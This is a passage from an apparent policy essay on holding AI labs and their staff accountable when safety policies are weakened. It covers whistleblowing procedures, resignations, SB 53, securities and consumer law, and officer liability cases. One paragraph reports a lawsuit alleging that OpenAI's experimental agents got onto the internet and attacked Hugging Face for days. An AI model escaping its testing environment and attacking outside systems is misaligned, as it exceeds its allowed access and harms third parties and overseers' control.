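It makes sense to start licensing with auditors. A licensing board must be able to tell negligence from an honest mistake. It can more easily check whether an auditor examined the evidence and had no stake in the company than whether a policy's author was right about the effects of a pause. Licensing every AI safety researcher would be premature, for much the same reason the ACM gave in 1999.

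Professions can also use their rules to protect themselves. NSPE's code banned competitive bidding, which kept engineers from undercutting each other, until the courts struck down the ban under antitrust law. If the leading AI companies helped write the licensing exam, they might make it harder for critics and newcomers to qualify.

### One employee's published reasons

An employee can also volunteer much of what a code would demand. At the end of October 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Karnofsky had helped to found, to work on Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published a few days later, Carlsmith (2025) gives his reasons and puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also thinks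 the benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the danger of building it, and that the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway.

On a strict reading of the codes' public safety clauses, he should not have joined Anthropic. He joined because he thinks it probably does more good than harm, and because he thinks he can help there even if it doesn't, though he isn't sure about either. He relies on the argument from competition, which the codes don't address, but he is unusually open about how much his case depends on it.

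In the essay, Carlsmith also discloses his Anthropic equity and AI-related stocks, and acknowledges that they could distort his judgment. A commenter asked why he would take equity at all, when a finding that Claude was unsafe could cost him a fortune. He replied that the conflict was real, but that he wanted the money partly to give away and partly for his own security and his family, and that he might give up the equity later. He therefore meets the codes' standard for disclosure but not IEEE's standard of avoiding conflicts whenever possible. Another Anthropic employee commented that equity barely affected their own decisions, and a reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them.

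Unlike Karnofsky, Carlsmith wrote down what he would do if he concluded that joining was a mistake. He aims to "simply admit that I messed up" and leave. The commitment is loose, since he alone decides whether it was a mistake, but readers can hold him to it.

Karnofsky is vaguer about when the company should stop. He thinks Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A commenter asked for the conditions and quoted an answer Karnofsky had given on a podcast. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would refuse to continue if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he couldn't tell what it wanted, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish. NSPE's duty to withdraw would apply much earlier, as soon as an employer insisted on work that fell below the profession's standards.

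Before joining, Carlsmith also negotiated what he could say in public. He may write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. These terms are fairly generous, but Anthropic must still approve anything specifically about his work there, which is the part of the company's work he knows best.

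## Check whether people inside could object

Carlsmith settled what he could say in public before he joined Anthropic. Few employees negotiate this, and how freely they can speak affects how much anyone can learn from their silence. Karnofsky defended version 3.0 at length against outside critics, but his colleagues could more easily find his mistakes, because they had seen the drafts and knew how the old policy worked in practice. If they could disagree without risking their jobs or their money, his reasons are more credible for having survived their scrutiny. Otherwise, he may have heard mainly from people who agreed with him.

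Suppose 20 employees think a policy change is dangerous, and each has a 10 percent chance of saying so publicly, whatever the others do. Outsiders then have an 88 percent chance of hearing from at least one of them. If fear of the consequences of speaking out cuts each employee's chance to 1 percent, the chance that outsiders hear from anyone falls to 18 percent, even though all 20 still think the change is dangerous.

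### Drafts, objections and the board

Objections help most while the author can still act on them, so it matters who saw drafts and how early. Anthropic seems to have done well on this. According to Thomas, staff could follow the early discussion for about a year and read near-final drafts for at least three months.

It is harder to tell what happened to their objections. Karnofsky answers more than a dozen questions in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but the only ones he traces to people who saw previews are about messaging. He mentions internal debate about the Roadmap but doesn't say whether any colleague opposed the change outright, or whether anyone kept a record of the objections and replies.

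The board should also see objections in the words of the people who made them. Anthropic has a similar rule for Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 of its safety policy, Anthropic asks staff to look for weaknesses in each report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must pass that feedback to the board and the Trust. Changes to the policy don't require this step, so the directors may have heard the case against version 3.0 only from the people proposing it. Anthropic could fix this by applying the Risk Report rule to policy changes.

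Karnofsky reported to the officer and is married to the company's president, so an employee who thought his draft was dangerous had to criticize the work of someone close to both. This is another obstacle, and no rule can fully remove it. Karnofsky may have welcomed criticism, and he takes a lot of it seriously in his post, but a cautious employee might still have kept quiet.

People sometimes speak more freely after they leave a company, but only if it lets them. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been making it very expensive for former employees to speak freely.

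### OpenAI's exit terms and the right to warn

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign, though he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

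Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X that "this is on me" and that he was embarrassed. He said he hadn't known about the equity provision but should have, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him so that the company could fix it.

Like Amodei with the leaked bill, Altman claimed responsibility because of his position and said he hadn't known the details. His claim was substantive because former employees could now ask him personally to release them. But Vox then published company documents that contained the equity provisions and Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but his claim that he hadn't known, which reduced his blame, was now the hardest part of his statement to believe.

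OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not enforce the terms, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other. The Information reported that whistleblowers also asked the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to investigate.

Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Anthropic added a version of that promise to its safety policy three months later, and it is still there. The policy forbids non-disparagement clauses that would stop people from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause exists. Former employees still owe the company confidentiality, which could prevent them from describing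 an internal debate in any detail.

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop terms that barred people from criticizing them over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because "they focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

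Their argument applies even more strongly to a change in a voluntary policy. A company that weakens its own policy by the proper procedure usually breaks no law, and it doesn't break the policy either.

### What Anthropic's staff can report

In December 2025, Anthropic published its procedure for reporting breaches of its safety policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps insiders at AI companies raise concerns, describes that version of the procedure in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Employees could report suspected noncompliance anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and Anthropic promised not to retaliate. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the president if they concerned the officer.

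AIWI welcomed Anthropic's commitment to monitor and review how well the procedure works, a commitment no other leading AI company had made publicly. Anthropic revised the procedure in February 2026 and posted the new text on March 24. Its current safety policy also sets minimum terms. Staff must have more than one person they can take reports to, including an executive who doesn't work under the officer. Anthropic must investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter, even on reports that turn out to be unfounded.

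These protections help someone who discovers, for example, that a team has skipped a required test. They would have done much less for an employee who thought in January 2026 that Anthropic was about to make a terrible mistake by dropping its commitment to pause. An investigator would have asked whether the company was following its policy, and it was, because the policy allowed the board to change it. The employee could have reported a procedural fault, such as a failure to consult the Trust, but not the decision itself.

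The report would also have gone to people with a stake in the change: the officer, who had to propose it, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who is Karnofsky's wife. Under the current policy, at least one board member must receive any report about the officer, but the president sits on the board and could be that member. Nothing suggests that she has mishandled a report. Still, the policy would be better if it named a recipient with no family or reporting tie to anyone involved, perhaps one of the Trust's members.

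Anthropic's unpublished rules may fill part of the gap. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic said its whistleblowing policy covered "credible safety concerns" even when nobody had violated a specific policy. It said the policy also covered pressure to compromise safety standards and misleading communications about AI. An employee who thought Anthropic was letting outsiders believe in a commitment it was about to drop could have reported it under that last category. Anthropic also said it broadly protected people who took a serious concern outside the company when internal channels had failed.

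Those answers go well beyond the procedure Anthropic published a month later, which covered only breaches of the safety policy. AIWI noted that the company dealt with other misconduct under policies not yet public. Anthropic could help by publishing those policies, because dissenters need to know the exact wording before taking a risk, and outsiders need it to judge whether silence means agreement.

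OpenAI's published policy is broader. The company released it in October 2024 and had expanded it from 3 pages to 13 by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The policy now treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, with examples such as unsafe model outputs and gaps in adversarial testing, and a concern may reach the board's safety committee. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and to check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases. But AIWI found no appeal process and no binding language that would let an employee enforce the promise not to retaliate.

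That last weakness is common in the United States, where most companies can dismiss staff at any time without giving a reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI employees could lose lucrative future payouts if the company fired them. A promise in a company policy may not reassure someone with that much to lose.

Reporting inside the company can also be riskier than it sounds. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75 percent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, while people who had done so accounted for 95 percent of the documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who reported internally would have faced retaliation about six times as often as the rest, but the true ratio could be quite different. A higher risk for internal reporters makes sense, though, because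 a company can't easily retaliate against someone it can't identify.

### What the law protects

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law or a company policy forbids retaliation. None of the three measures that deal specifically with AI clearly covers an employee who objects only to a lawful weakening of a safety policy.

| Measure | Status | What staff can report | Would an objection to a lawful weakening count? |
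|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Only if the employee can connect it to such a danger or violation |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill from May 2025; not law as of January 2026 | Violations of federal law, some security failures, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Possibly, if the danger already exists |
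| EU AI Act, Article 87 | In force since August 2026 | Breaches of the act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Possibly, but courts have yet to decide |

SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish "covered employees" for making certain reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report, but doesn't have to be right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter.

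An opponent of version 3.0 would have struggled to meet the act's standard of a "specific and substantial danger". The requirements that Anthropic weakened applied to models it didn't yet have, so the danger was a prediction. In Karnofsky's "grey zone", where the company itself can't find compelling evidence of a danger, an employee will also find it hard to show that the danger is specific. An employee would have a better case if Anthropic had misled the public about whether it was following its policy, because the act prohibits that.

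The act also defines covered employees narrowly, as only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who trains models may know as much about the danger but not qualify. AIWI noticed that OpenAI doesn't restrict who can use its anonymous channel for these reports, which suggests the company treats everyone as covered. Other companies could easily do the same. The act doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

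The federal bill would protect more people, including former employees and contractors, and would let them seek reinstatement and back pay. It would protect reports about a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger, even if the company had broken no law. Of the three measures, this comes closest to what the signers of the 2024 letter wanted. A dissenter could argue that removing a safeguard is a failure to respond appropriately, though they would still have to show that the danger was substantial and specific. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

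Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. The directive also covers acts that are technically lawful but defeat the purpose of the rules, which could help someone who objects to the weakening of a safety policy. In some cases it protects people who go public, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act. It is less clear how much the directive would help an employee in San Francisco.

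General whistleblower laws add some protection when a company tells investors about its safety policy. An employee who believed the company was misleading shareholders about its safeguards could report it to the SEC. Telling only the employer first would be risky, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that the main federal protection against retaliation for such reports doesn't cover people who have told only their employer.

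The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did endorse SB 53 before it passed.

A law that protected every disagreement about company policy would be hard to write and probably unwise. Employees object to decisions all the time, and a court couldn't sensibly decide which objections to a safety policy were good ones. A company could itself make a narrower promise that nobody will suffer for objecting in writing to a proposed weakening of the policy before the board votes on it. The promise would cover a definite period and document, so people could tell whether the company had kept it.

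### Leaving instead

An employee who can't change a decision can still resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" and called staying to complain "voice." He warned that the people who care most about a decline in quality are often the first to leave, so an organization can lose its best critics just when it needs them.

Two researchers left Anthropic within weeks of each other in 2026. One was Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He announced his resignation on X on September 8. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought that neither they nor their competitors were developing AI responsibly (Huamani, 2026). He accused them of "gambling with our lives". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported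 that his main concern was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own abilities. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a good answer to the suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are a form of advertising, though it doesn't show that he is right about the danger, since people can give up a lot of money for a mistaken belief. His case also shows that leaving can mean giving up unvested equity, even at a company that doesn't threaten the equity people have already earned.

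His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. It prompted Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, to explain why he left sooner than he had planned to. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that AI companies were on track to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society and that competition pushed all of them to underinvest in safety. He described former colleagues who were terrified of what they were building. They felt they might take part in enormous harm if they continued, but that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

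Benton was about to join METR, which had developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with Karnofsky. Benton doubted there would be the political will to restrain AI development while outsiders couldn't see what was happening inside the companies. He wanted companies to report more about their progress and accidents, write safety policies that met minimum standards, and let independent assessors check that they were following those policies. Version 3.0 provides some of that reporting, but Anthropic alone decides what its policy has to contain.

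Neither man gave version 3.0 as his reason for leaving, so neither departure counts as a resignation over it. Both objected to the race among the companies as a whole. If nobody resigned over the policy change, that doesn't prove much either, because someone who opposed it might reasonably have stayed. Resigning wouldn't have restored the old commitment, and Anthropic might still have seemed the best place to work on safety.

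Resignation is also a clumsy way to object to a single decision. The public learns that someone was unhappy, but a departing employee who respects confidentiality can't explain which argument they lost or who overruled them. Anthropic could make resigning a bit less costly by letting people who leave over a major weakening of the safety policy keep the equity due to vest in the next few months. Some people would probably use the offer to leave for other reasons, but the company could limit it to those who had objected in writing before the vote.

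### The case for keeping debate private

Anthropic has good reasons not to publish everything its staff say about a draft. Some comments would reveal security weaknesses or plans that competitors could use. Staff may also stop thinking aloud if they expect strangers to quote them. An employee might be more willing to tell Karnofsky that his argument was bad if the exchange would stay private.

The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence. In 1993, members of its interest rate committee learned that the public would be able to read transcripts of their meetings about five years later. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members then became less likely to voice disagreement in the meetings. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity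 among less experienced members after the same change, but those members came better prepared, and the researchers judged that the overall effect was probably good.

Central bankers have secure jobs and fixed terms, so employees who could lose their jobs would probably react more strongly to publicity. That is a good reason not to publish who said what about version 3.0, but a much weaker reason to keep objections from the board, which already handles confidential material, or to avoid telling the public whether anyone objected. The Federal Reserve announces how each member voted, including dissenters, on the day of the decision.

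Anthropic could report, without identifying anyone, roughly how many people objected to a change, what their strongest arguments were and whether the directors had read them. A small team would have to be careful, because colleagues can often guess who made an argument. Karnofsky shouldn't quote a colleague's objection without permission, but he could say whether he received any he couldn't answer.

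## Find out where the law already holds individuals liable

The law gives limited help to employees who object when a lab weakens its safety policy, and even less to critics who want the person responsible penalized. Legislators wrote the new AI statutes for companies, so anyone looking for personal liability has to turn to older laws about investors, consumers, corporate officers and obstruction of justice, which were not written with safety policies in mind.

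### What the AI statutes require

California's SB 53 turned some voluntary commitments into legal duties in January 2026. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law doesn't stop a company from loosening its framework, but a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

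The act doesn't specify what counts as an adequate justification, so a paragraph about competition might be enough. But the justification has to be honest, because Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

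Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day it released the policy, which would have easily met the 30-day rule. But the rule may not have applied, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company with two documents can weaken the voluntary one without changing the one the state enforces.

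The ban on false statements covers both documents. A critic could argue that the opening commitment in version 2.2 misled people in January and February 2026, when its replacement was nearly finished. Anthropic could answer that it was still following the old policy, which remained in force. That would probably be a good defense. Karnofsky would not face the penalty in any case, because it applies only to large frontier developers.

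The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns that in less than 18 hours. Still, a company can now be fined for breaking a commitment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have violated the act by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

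New York and the European Union also penalize the company.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | The large developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The large developer |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Commission can fine companies since August 2026 | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The model's provider |

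New York's legislature originally wanted penalties of $10 million and $30 million. An amendment cut them and adopted California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The state attorney general can sue a large developer for missing reports or false statements, and courts can issue injunctions, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

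The EU act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Anthropic and other companies that signed the accompanying code of practice agreed to send the EU's AI Office any update to their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office might therefore learn that a company has weakened its framework before California requires the company to tell the public.

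All these laws let companies decide most of what their policies contain. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach because AI companies hold much of the technical expertise and the evidence is changing quickly. It recommends that governments check what companies tell them. Such checks can expose a false claim about a safeguard, but they won't necessarily stop a company from openly removing one.

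Congress could still replace the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a bipartisan House draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft has become law. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), a Lawfare analysis published after the midterm elections, predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive for now but calls a federal standard possible.

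### Who is liable to investors

Securities law can hold individuals liable for false or misleading statements to investors. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement signed by its chief executive, its senior finance and accounting officers and a majority of its directors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue every signer and every director if the document contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. A director or officer can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what the document said.

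This liability begins only when the registration statement takes effect, and the version Anthropic filed in October 2026 is preliminary. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If investors could prove that the final version materially misdescribed Anthropic's safeguards, Dario and Daniela Amodei could be liable as directors. Karnofsky could be liable only if he signed the document or agreed to be named in it as an expert, even if he had written everything in it about the safety policy.

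Investors can also sue for fraud under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which forbids anyone to "make" an untrue statement of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court had to decide who "makes" a statement. Janus Capital Management ran a family of mutual funds and had allegedly helped to write their prospectuses. Investors complained that the prospectuses misled them into believing the managers would curb market timing, a kind of rapid trading that hurts long-term investors. But a legally separate entity with its own board owned the funds and had filed the prospectuses.

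The Court ruled five to four that the maker of a statement is "the person or entity with ultimate authority over the statement". It compared the managers to a speechwriter, who may draft every line but doesn't control what the speaker says. Investors therefore couldn't sue the managers as makers of the statements.

Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0 but couldn't approve it, was in a similar position. But he published his own post under his name and wrote that the views were his, so a court would almost certainly treat him as the post's maker. By taking responsibility in public, he gave up some of the protection that *Janus* gives an unnamed drafter.

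He probably didn't give up much. Investors would have to show that he knowingly or recklessly said something false that mattered to their investment, and most of his post is opinion and prediction. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a section 11 case, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can still mislead by leaving out important facts about its basis. His claim that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls in its risk assessments carries more legal risk than his forecast about what a pause would achieve, because he, unlike investors, was there when those calls were made.

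*Janus* doesn't protect a drafter who knowingly helps spread a lie. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed investors false claims from his boss about a company's assets. He wasn't the maker of those claims, but in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) the Supreme Court held him liable for taking part in a fraudulent scheme. Unlike private investors, the SEC can also pursue people who knowingly or recklessly help someone else commit fraud.

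Courts are reluctant to treat broad statements of principle as promises to investors. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, left over breaches of an ethics code he had publicly championed. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017 because it considered the code aspirational. Parts of a safety policy are much more specific. A company that says it tests its models every three months is making a claim investors can check, whereas "we take safety seriously" would probably be treated like Hewlett-Packard's code.

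An author could also be liable for insider trading. Someone who knows that a company is about to drop an important safeguard, and sells shares before the public finds out, may be guilty if the news would matter to investors. This applies equally to directors, officers and researchers with access to the drafts.

### Taking part in deception

Consumer-protection law comes closest to holding liable someone who writes a safety policy change but is neither an officer nor a director. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against individuals who took part directly in a company's deceptive practices or had authority to control them. To recover money from them, it must generally also show that they knew about the deception or were recklessly indifferent to the truth.

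The FTC used this power against James Cory Rellas, chief executive of the alcohol delivery service Drizly, after hackers obtained the data of about 2.5 million customers. The FTC alleged that Drizly had claimed to protect customer data properly while neglecting basic security. The final order, in 2023, applied to Rellas as well as the company. If he takes a sufficiently senior role at another business that collects data from more than 25,000 people, he must make sure it has a security program. An order like this has one advantage over a fine, which is that it affects how the person does their next job.

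California has used its consumer law against an AI company, though not yet against an individual. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported that the state sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI's experimental agents got onto the internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models and failed to follow its internal policies.

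The state brought the case under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than SB 53. That makes sense if it wants to change how OpenAI works, because SB 53 provides only for a fine, while the older laws let a court order the company to stop. The complaint lists two OpenAI entities and 100 "Does", placeholders that let the state add defendants once it identifies them. Some could be individuals, since the unfair-competition law applies to people as well as companies, and courts have held individuals liable for unlawful practices they personally took part in.

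Karnofsky's part in version 3.0 would easily count as participation, but a deception would be hard to find because Anthropic announced what it was removing. A critic would have a better case with May 2025, when Anthropic publicly repeated its commitment while Karnofsky was pushing internally to replace the policy. To hold him liable, a regulator would have to show that the statement was deceptive, that it mattered to customers, and that he took part in making it or had authority over it. Nothing public shows that he wrote or approved the statement. His claim of responsibility would also fit this charge badly, because it is about the later change.

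### An officer's duty to notice

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law determines what its directors and officers owe the company. Directors have long had a duty of oversight. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, and they can't ignore the warnings it produces. In January 2023, a Delaware court ruled in a case about McDonald's that officers have this duty too.

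The officer was David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. The court said that an officer's duty usually covers only their own area, though an officer who sees a serious enough danger elsewhere may have to report it. Under this rule, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could be personally liable to the company for deliberately doing nothing after learning that staff were skipping required safety tests.

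This duty is much harder to use against someone who weakens a policy. The plaintiff has to prove bad faith, so even a seriously mistaken decision isn't enough. Courts have mostly applied the duty to companies that broke the law, and have been reluctant to second-guess how much business risk a company accepts. Version 3.0 was a deliberate decision that took a year, which is nearly the opposite of ignoring a problem. Karnofsky also may not count as an officer, since he is an adviser.

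The claim would also belong to Anthropic, not to the public. Shareholders can sometimes sue on a company's behalf, but they must first ask the board to act or show why asking would be pointless. The McDonald's shareholders didn't meet this requirement, so the court dismissed their case against Fairhurst a few weeks after ruling that he owed the duty.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has an additional duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so other people who might die in a catastrophe can't use it to challenge a weakened safety policy.

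### Two security officers

The law has pursued individuals over computer security, a field close to AI safety, and two cases suggest what gets people into trouble.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in November 2016 when hackers told the company they had taken data on millions of its users and drivers. The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had recently testified in that investigation. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through a program meant to reward people who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later.

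In 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction of justice and misprision (knowing about a felony and concealing it). He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). The court stressed the importance of "transparency even in failure situations", particularly during a federal investigation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The docket for the Supreme Court's *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) shows that he petitioned the Court in March 2026.

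Timothy Brown ran security at SolarWinds, a company whose software Russian hackers used to break into its customers' systems. In 2023 the SEC sued both him and the company, relying partly on a security statement on SolarWinds' website that described strong passwords and careful limits on who could use which systems. According to the SEC, Brown had warned internally that the company's security left critical assets very vulnerable. *SEC Enforcement* (2025), a blog post for corporate lawyers, called the decision to charge a security officer "unusual".

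In July 2024 a judge threw out most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, but allowed fraud claims over certain security disclosures to proceed against Brown (Parker Poe, *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action*, 2025). A year later the two sides told the court they had reached a settlement in principle. In November 2025 the SEC instead dropped the case for good, citing only its discretion and adding that the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases (SEC, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). The court filing didn't address what had changed (McGuireWoods, *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO*, 2025).

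Prosecutors proved that Sullivan had hidden a crime from an agency that was investigating his company. The SEC accused Brown of letting the public believe SolarWinds' security was better than it was, but never had to prove it. The cases also involved different laws. The surviving claims against Brown depended on what SolarWinds told investors, whereas the criminal case against Sullivan didn't depend on Uber's statements to investors.

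Public statements like SolarWinds' still carry legal risk. The judge had found the allegations strong enough to proceed, and different commissioners might have continued the case. An AI company's safety policy is a similar kind of document, since outsiders rely on it to learn about protections they can't inspect. An author who writes that a safeguard works, but tells colleagues that it doesn't, would be in roughly the position the SEC said Brown was in.

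Neither man faced charges for choosing a weak security policy. If SolarWinds had announced that it was relaxing its password rules because they slowed down its engineers, customers might have left, but the SEC would have had much less to allege.

Sullivan's case also shows that the person held liable isn't always the one with the most power. Evidence at his trial indicated that Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, knew about the payment to the hackers, but prosecutors never charged him.

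### Who pays in the end

Even when an individual is liable, the company often pays. Delaware lets a corporation indemnify its directors, officers and employees, which means paying their legal fees and often their settlements and judgments. The person must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests, or at least not harming them. The company can also pay their legal fees before the case ends.

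California gives employees further protection. Employers there must generally cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs, even if the employee acted unlawfully, unless the employee believed at the time that the act was unlawful. If someone sued Karnofsky for drafting a policy that Anthropic had asked him to draft, he would have a good argument that Anthropic had to pay for his defense.

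Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which can pay when the company is bankrupt or the law forbids it to indemnify someone. For instance, in a suit brought on the company's own behalf, Delaware law lets the company cover an individual's expenses but not the damages, because it would be paying itself. Insurance can cover those damages. An author who is neither a director nor an officer should check the policy, since some policies cover other employees only for certain kinds of claims.

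These arrangements protect people very well. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in the previous 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs out of their own pockets. Most directors seem to go through their careers without ever paying personally. Executives may well pay more often, because outside directors are not employees and seldom commit the misconduct themselves.

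Indemnification and insurance protect dishonest people least. Insurers typically refuse to pay once a court has made a final finding of fraud, and the SEC often requires people who settle to agree not to pass their penalties on to anyone else. The SEC also considers it against public policy for companies to indemnify people for liability under the Securities Act. An employee sentenced to probation has to serve it personally, and having their legal bills paid doesn't restore their reputation.

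Indemnifying honest employees makes sense, because few people would agree to run safety at an AI company if they could lose their home over one reasonable mistake, and those who did might avoid writing anything down. But it also means that someone who says "I take responsibility" is rarely offering to pay. An author who wanted to offer that would have to say so and give up some of this protection.

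### Does the law reward candor?

Present law seems to treat people who conceal or lie much more harshly than people who openly weaken a policy. The cases mostly support this. Sullivan hid a breach, Lorenzo passed on false figures, and the claims against Brown and Rellas were about misleading assurances. Karnofsky announced the removal of a safeguard and gave his reasons, and it is hard to find a law that would make him liable for that alone.

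The first of two important exceptions is an open announcement that contains a lie. If a company said it was dropping a safeguard because nobody could build it, while its engineers were reporting that they could, the announcement might break SB 53 or securities law.

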